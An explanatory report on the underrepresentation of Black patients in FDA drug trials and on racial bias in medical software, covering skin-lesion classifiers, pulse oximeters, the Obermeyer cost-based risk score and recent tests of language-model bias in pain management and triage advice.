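Black people make up nearly 14% of the US population, but they were only about 3% of participants in the main trials for the typical new drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2025. With so few Black patients, a trial often can't show whether a drug works differently for them. Collections of medical images have similar gaps, and some software trained on them makes more mistakes on dark skin. Enrolling more Black patients in drug trials would not improve skin-cancer software, because that software is trained on photo archives.

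### The Black share of trial participants

The FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* gives figures on race for 45 of the 46 drugs it covers. For the median drug, 3% of trial participants were Black. The share was at least 14% for eight drugs and rounded to zero for nine. About 10% of all participants were Black, but three quarters of them were in trials of just four drugs: a painkiller, a cholesterol drug, a gonorrhea treatment and an antibody that protects babies from a respiratory virus. The combined share can therefore look adequate even though most drugs have hardly any data on Black patients.

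Population share is only a rough benchmark for trial enrollment, because some diseases are more common among Black people and others less. Comparing trial participants with the people who have the disease also shows large gaps. Loree and colleagues, cited in *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments*, found that 3.1% of participants were Black in trials of cancer drugs approved from 2008 to 2018. Black people's share of US cancer cases was more than four times as large. In trials of the cancer drugs approved in 2025, the share of Black participants was still about 3%. In large trials of how diabetes drugs affect the heart, between 2.3% and 9.7% of participants were Black, according to *The diabetes cardiovascular outcomes trials and racial and ethnic minority enrollment*, although type 2 diabetes disproportionately affects Black Americans.

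Black representation in clinical trials shows little sign of improving. Zaaijer and Groen (2025), in *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, counted the trials in which the Black share of participants was not significantly below the census figure. The proportion of such trials peaked among drugs approved in 2019 and then fell, to only 12 of 53 in 2023. That trend rests on just seven yearly figures, but another measure shows no increase either. *Innovative Development of Research Engagement Manual* reports that nine drug programs had more than 10% Black participants in 2023, and the FDA's figures show eight in 2025.

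The main evidence that Black patients are not underrepresented in trials comes from the FDA. It counted only U.S. participants in trials it had reported on from 2015 to 2019 and found that 16.3% were Black, compared with 13.4% of the population (CenterWatch's *FDA*).

### Why the share is low

These findings are compatible because most participants now live outside the United States. Companies usually run one large international trial and submit the results to regulators in several countries. They prefer countries that have adopted a common set of trial standards. Less than 3% of their trials take place in countries that have not fully joined that system, including many in sub-Saharan Africa. Zaaijer and Groen found that the median share of participants based in the US fell from 47% for drugs approved in 2020 to 25% for those approved in 2023. Trials held entirely in the US had an average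 Black share of 17.7%.

Trial location does not fully explain the low share of Black participants. Cancer trials in their data were 40% US-based on average. If US sites had enrolled Black patients at the 16.3% rate, the overall Black share would have been at least 6.5%, even with no Black participants abroad, but it was 4%. Trials of skin treatments were 61% US-based, which would imply a Black share of about 10%, but theirs was also 4%. Among the drugs approved in 2025, a treatment for motion sickness and an eye drop for age-related blurred vision were each tested entirely in the US on nearly 700 people, only 5% of whom were Black.

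Eligibility rules account for some of the shortfall. Many cancer trials require a minimum count of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. Duffy null, an inherited trait common among African Americans, lowers this count without raising the risk of infection. A standard cutoff can therefore exclude Black people who could safely take part. The FDA acknowledged this problem in guidance described in *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* (Eglovitch, 2026).

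Distrust is a common explanation for why Black patients are missing from clinical trials, and they have good historical reasons for it. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. *Promoting Diversity through an Understanding of Barriers and Drivers* lists distrust alongside low awareness of trials, language barriers and practical difficulties such as travel.

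But distrust probably explains less than people often assume, at least in cancer. Unger and colleagues (2021) pooled US studies of cancer patients invited to join a trial. About 58% of Black patients agreed, compared with 55% of white patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who distrust doctors may be less likely to reach a clinic that offers trials, so these studies could miss some of the effect of distrust. Still, the results suggest hospitals would enroll more Black patients if they opened more trials where those patients get care and invited more of them to join.

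### What small numbers do to a result

Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants, of whom 50 are Black, and half of each group responds to the drug. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance. For a response rate *p* among *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives

- √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points for the Black patients;
- √(0.5 × 0.5 / 950) ≈ 1.6 percentage points for everyone else.

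The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64% for the 50 Black patients and from 47% to 53% for the others. If the drug worked for 40% of Black patients and 50% of other people, the trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the drug with a placebo among Black patients is harder still, since only about 25 of them would receive each. Rare side effects can also go undetected. If one Black patient in 100 has a serious reaction, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 will have it.

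Enrolling Black patients in proportion to their share of the population would raise their number from 50 to 137, but the standard error would still be 4.3 points. To get a reliable answer for Black patients, a company has to recruit more of them than their population share or combine several trials.

Many drugs may not affect racial groups differently. Zaaijer and Groen argue that enrollment matters because some genetic variants that affect how the body processes drugs are much more common in some populations. They cite a variant of the gene CYP3A4 with a frequency of 76.5% in people of African ancestry and 2.8% in people of European ancestry. They concede that self-reported race is an imprecise proxy for genes, and that testing patients for the variants would eventually be better.

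### Software that selects trial patients

In 2021, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues published Trial Pathfinder, a program that tests whether eligibility rules for clinical trials are stricter than necessary. They used the health records of about 61,000 Americans with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed drug trials. The program dropped one or more rules, recalculated who would have qualified, and estimated how much longer patients lived on the drug than on the comparison treatment. Many rules, including several based on laboratory values, made little difference to the estimated benefit. With a looser set of rules, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the drugs appeared slightly more effective.

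This is good evidence that companies could safely relax some rules, but doing so would not necessarily raise the share of eligible patients who are Black. If 50 of 1,000 eligible patients are Black and looser rules double the number for every race, 100 of 2,000 will be Black, still 5%. The share rises only if the discarded rules had excluded Black patients more often than others, as a minimum neutrophil count can. The simulation also could not show which eligible patients would have enrolled.

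Newer programs use language models to compare a patient's record with a trial's requirements. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and elsewhere described one such program, TrialGPT, in 2024. In a small test, it cut the time people spent screening patients by about 43%. The researchers mainly measured its accuracy on invented patients, so their results don't show how it affects the racial mix of real trials.

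Such software could narrow the gap by finding eligible patients whose doctors would not have thought of a trial. But it could widen the gap if richer hospitals adopt it first, because it may then mainly find more of the patients whom trials already reach. *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* points out that safety-net hospitals, which treat many uninsured and minority patients, often lack the staff and money to run trials. To determine whether the software narrows or widens the gap, a study would have to compare enrollment by race before and after hospitals introduced it.

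### US rules on diversity plans

In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA a diversity action plan before a pivotal trial, the kind that supports a drug's approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, the company must set enrollment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them, and explain how it will meet them. But according to JD Supra, the requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA issues final guidance.

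As of August 2026, the FDA had not issued final guidance on diversity action plans for clinical trials. It published a draft in June 2024 and had a legal deadline of June 26, 2025, for the final version, according to FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025). In January 2025 it removed the draft from its website after President Trump's executive orders against diversity programs. A court later ordered the government to restore the page, and FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) now carries a notice that the administration rejects it. The FDA cannot demand plans until the guidance is final, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*, so the law requiring them has so far had no binding effect.

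The FDA has instead issued advice. Its final guidance, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (December 2025), recommends ways to enroll a representative population, including dropping unnecessary exclusions, requiring fewer visits and recruiting in places such as churches and barbershops. An earlier version had "diversity" in its title, and the new one avoids the word. In *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), the law firm King & Spalding criticizes the FDA for not explaining how it will tell a real difference between groups from chance. That is a serious omission, because a company could follow all the advice and still have too few Black patients to show whether a difference is real.

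In July 2026 the FDA also finalized three documents on eligibility for cancer trials, including the one that discusses Duffy null. Like the December guidance, they recommend changes but do not set enrollment targets.

### How a model can fail a small group unnoticed

Developers usually train medical software on hospital records and image collections, which also have gaps. Most public collections of skin images show mainly light skin or do not record skin type. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of the images in one review had a skin type label.

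A model can have a low overall error rate and still fail often on a small group, and training can even favor such a model. Suppose skin-cancer software is trained on 950 pictures of light skin and 50 of dark skin. A model that relies on redness, which is harder to see on dark skin, might make 58 mistakes, 20 of them on dark skin. A model that relies on texture might make 60, only 3 of them on dark skin. Training that minimizes total errors would select the model that relies on redness.

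The developer may not notice a higher error rate on dark skin, because a test set with the same mix as the training set has few pictures of dark skin. If the pictures have no skin type labels, the developer can't calculate error rates for each skin type.

### Skin-image classifiers on dark skin

In the best-known test of this problem, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 pictures of skin growths that a biopsy had confirmed as malignant or harmless. It includes similar numbers of patients with light, medium and dark skin. They tested three existing models on it and measured each model's AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen cancer than to a randomly chosen harmless growth. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The models achieved between 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin and between 0.50 and 0.57 on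 the darkest, so on dark skin they were hardly better than guessing.

Later studies mostly found a smaller gap in the same direction. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined six studies that reported results by skin type. The average AUROC was 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. The setting mattered about as much, with an average of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone pictures. A patient with dark skin who uses a phone app may face both disadvantages, although the review did not measure them together.

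General-purpose chatbots can have the same weakness. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* summarizes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images, in which it was significantly less accurate at recognizing melanoma on medium and dark skin. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so that result is weak evidence about current ones. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports a 10-point difference in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a chatbot built for dermatology.

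The choice of measure affects how bad the problem looks. In *Predictive Representativity* (2025), models trained on HAM10000, a common skin cancer dataset, had about the same overall accuracy on a new set of patients as on the original one, and they detected most cancers on both lighter and darker skin. But their positive predictive value was clearly lower for darker skin, meaning that a larger share of the lesions they flagged as cancer were not, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies. Positive predictive value also falls when a disease is rarer in a group, so this result alone does not prove that the models are worse at identifying cancer on dark skin.

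Disparities can also arise in medical images that don't show skin color. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, describes repeated findings that chest X-ray software misses disease more often in some groups, and that the gaps can be larger for Black women.

### Approved devices and pulse oximeters

Doctors often can't check whether a medical AI product has such a gap. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed public FDA documents for 692 AI devices and found the race or ethnicity of the test patients for only 3.6% of the devices. Documents can list patients' race without reporting accuracy for each group, so buyers could compare results by race for even fewer devices. Some makers may have measured accuracy by race without publishing it.

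A model can also inherit an error from an instrument. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light gets through. Its readings are often too high for people with dark skin, because skin pigment absorbs some of the light. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings with blood tests from the same hospital patients. When the oximeter showed an apparently safe level of 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

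If a hospital uses these readings in software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, a Black patient with dangerously low oxygen can look healthier than a white patient in the same condition. The developer might not discover the error, especially if the outcome the software predicts is also measured by the oximeter. For example, if the software predicts that a patient's reading won't drop below 90%, and the true level does but the reading doesn't, the records will show a stable patient and a correct prediction. In January 2025, the FDA proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and a wider range of skin tones.

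### Would more representative data be enough?

Daneshjou and colleagues closed the performance gap between light and dark skin in two of their models by training them further on the diverse DDI pictures. This is strong evidence that better data helps, and it shows that dark skin is not inherently too difficult for such software, at least on pictures from the same source.

Models trained on equal numbers of pictures of lighter and darker skin are not always equally accurate. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (Aggarwal, 2021) compared two models trained to tell two skin cancers apart, one on 150 pictures of lighter skin and the other on 150 pictures of darker skin. The second was less accurate, but both sets were small, and the pictures of darker skin may have shown harder cases or been of poorer quality.

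It is also uncertain what a balanced dataset should contain. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that models trained separately for light, medium and dark skin generally did better than one model trained on a balanced mixture. A clinic could use a different model for each skin type, but it would need enough pictures of each and a reliable way to classify patients. The Fitzpatrick scale is poorly suited to classifying them because it describes how skin reacts to sunlight, not its color.

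Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) challenge the emphasis on skin tone most directly, arguing in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* that models often fail in poorer clinics because patients there have different diseases. Image archives are full of possible cancers, while many patients have eczema, ringworm or scabies. A model trained on cancer pictures had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across categories) of 62% on familiar conditions. On a collection of mostly noncancerous conditions, it reached only 21%, even after the researchers fitted a new classifier to its output. The gaps between skin tones on the DDI pictures were 10 to 18 points, and the group with the worst results varied by model.

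Kunwor and colleagues are probably right that adding pictures of possible cancers on dark skin will not teach a model to recognize eczema. But their comparison does not show that skin tone is unimportant. The large drop and the skin-tone gaps come from different tasks, and the test had only 55 to 77 pictures for each skin-tone group. They also defined the gap as the difference between the best and worst groups, which will usually be above zero by chance even if a model performs equally well on every group.

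When the researchers started with a model trained on a wide range of skin diseases, about ten labeled examples of each type of condition were enough to match or exceed the accuracy they got from the full training set. Their results suggest that a clinic could improve a model by collecting about that many examples from its own patients, though it would need far more to check whether the model works equally well for each group.

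More data also will not correct wrong measurements or labels. Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists, whose judgments often serve as labels, were less accurate on dark skin. Additional oximeter readings from Black patients would contain the same error as the existing ones. And if hospitals have spent less on Black patients' care, a model that predicts medical costs can underestimate how sick those patients are, no matter how many of them are in its training data.

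## Scoring patients for extra care by what they cost

US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated team of nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients given the same score by a widely used product. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Predicting a different outcome greatly reduced the gap, but including more Black patients in the data would not have fixed it.

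Language models could bring another kind of bias into care if their advice depends on who the patient is. A 2025 study found that the advice did, but two 2026 tests found no clear effect of race.

### The score and the program

High-risk care management programs give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and nurses who coordinate their treatment. The programs are expensive, so a health system has to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers use risk scores for this purpose on about 200 million Americans a year.

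Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such score at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race.

The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enroll them.

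### Sicker at the same score

The researchers measured illness separately from cost by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8.

A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so laboratory results and blood pressure readings are a useful check. By these measures too, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

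However, Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have almost the same medical costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A company that checked its predictions only against medical bills would have found little wrong with them.

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their average cost was still higher overall ($8,442, compared with $7,540) because they had more illnesses. They also needed different care, with less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

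Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time away from work and children. Distrust and doctors' own biases may also contribute. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

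### Right about cost and wrong about health

Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, each have four equally severe chronic conditions. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. Denise lives far from the clinic and misses some appointments, so her care costs $8,000.

The software has no data on either woman's race, but it has last year's bills and correctly predicts that this year's will be similar. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, Carol gets in and Denise does not.

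Ruth, a Black patient, has five conditions that also cost $2,000 each. Her score is $10,000, the same as Carol's, and both women cost exactly what the software predicted. The score is therefore calibrated for cost, but Ruth has to be sicker than Carol to get the same score.

A more accurate forecast can make this problem worse. A cruder model that used only the number of conditions each woman had would overestimate Denise's bills, but it would give her the same score as Carol, who is equally sick.

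COMPAS has a similar weakness because arrests are an imperfect record of crime, but Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the bills with medical test results.

### What a different label changes

In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In it, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

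The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no software could predict perfectly. It also never replaced a healthy white patient with a sicker white one. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity and is probably higher than a new score would achieve.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label by training three new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

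| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for extra care. It also selected patients who accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which is a drawback if the aim is to save money.

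There were reasons to choose cost as the label. These programs are partly meant to reduce spending, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the patients with the highest bills are not necessarily those whose bills care management can reduce. It mainly works by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore a better label even for an insurer that cares only about money, and it would also select more Black patients.

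### Doctors' decisions

Doctors made the decision for patients between the two thresholds, and could have used information from those patients' records to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

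This is good evidence of a disparity in practice, because the hospital was using the score to make real decisions. It is less certain how much being excluded harmed patients' health. The researchers ruled out a large effect of the program on patients' test results within the same year, but the program could have helped in other ways or over a longer period.

### The manufacturer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their study, and the company repeated the analysis on national data covering about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

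The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the same features and training method. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. They planned to keep working together, with the researchers unpaid, and hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical center. The manufacturer's test largely resolves that concern for its product, but not for its competitors'.

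There is much less evidence about whether patients benefited from the repair. In responses summarized in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one insurer said it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business," including care management. This shows that such tools remained common, but not whether they still predicted cost.

### New York's investigation

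The Science paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth Group dated October 25, 2019. They told the company to show that the software, made by its subsidiary Optum, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

The regulators objected to the algorithm's reliance on past spending, writing that it appeared to "inherently prioritize white patients" who had had better access to care (Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). They also demanded that the software not perpetuate racially disparate impacts. Showing that the scores predicted cost equally well for both races would not have met that demand.

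The letter said New York law prohibits insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. The letter was the first step in an investigation and did not ban the product. It is unclear how the investigation ended.

### Identical patients, different advice

A hospital could also ask a language model which patients need urgent attention or further tests. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

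The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further testing for those described as low-income. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

The income result resembles the problem with the cost score, since poorer patients would get less care for the same illness. The models tended to recommend more care for Black patients, but extra care can also do harm. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, and a doctor who sends a patient for a psychiatric evaluation may overlook a physical illness.

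This was an experiment and did not affect anyone's treatment. The researchers still planned to pilot models in hospitals.

### Pain and triage tests in 2026

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) reported much more reassuring results. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 56 invented cases. The prompt either stated the patient's sex and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) or implied them with a name.

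None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Six were significant under a less strict correction, and all six favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned on offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than white men. Older models had done worse on the main set of cases, where earlier researchers found that the treatment GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended differed by race and gender.

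The choice of model affected opioid recommendations far more than the patient's race did. Between 6% and 93% of responses recommended a high dose for a white man, depending on the model and its settings.

The study also shows that the effect of a single name can look like racial bias. Google's Gemma 3 gave slightly higher pain ratings to all the other groups than to white men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two names used for white men, Greg Baker, and it almost disappeared with the other, Todd Walsh.

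These results are strong evidence against a large racial bias in the tested models' pain ratings. The evidence about opioids is weaker because those estimates were less precise. The commercial models were also mostly smaller, cheaper ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Triage, the decision about who needs care first, seems more sensitive to the patient's background. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) added one fact at a time to children's emergency cases and told the models to ignore it unless it changed the clinical urgency. A small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its urgency rating 16% of the time. Further training on triage cases reduced that to 5%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently more stable.

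Those figures combine race with facts such as insurance, housing and arrival by ambulance, so they are not estimates of racial bias. The comparison case also had no added fact, so some of the changes may have come from adding a line of text, whatever it said.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed only the patient's gender and name and found that the effect varied by race. Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to underrate the urgency of women's cases than of men's, with a ratio of 1.46 among Black patients and 1.14 among Asian patients. Among Asian patients, GPT-4.1 Nano was more likely to underrate the urgency of men's cases. The study did not link these ratings to patients' outcomes.

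A test that changes only race or gender can also miss bias in the medical notes. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), nine models all tended to recommend less intensive treatment when the notes described a patient in stigmatizing language. If doctors write about Black patients this way more often, a model could give worse advice about their care without responding to race.

### A model the public already uses

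In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives medical guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a test from that month. Researchers asked the tool how urgently a patient should seek care, and varied whether the patient was Black or white, a man or a woman, or faced a barrier to getting care.

None of these had a significant effect. In clear-cut urgent cases, the tool recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. With 112 responses in each group, that is a difference of only three responses, so the test could not rule out a substantial bias in either direction.

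Other failures were much clearer. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time when the prompt included a remark playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without one. The tool also underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. Across all the clear-cut urgent cases, only 35 responses recommended too little urgency, including those 28, so there were few other errors to compare by race.
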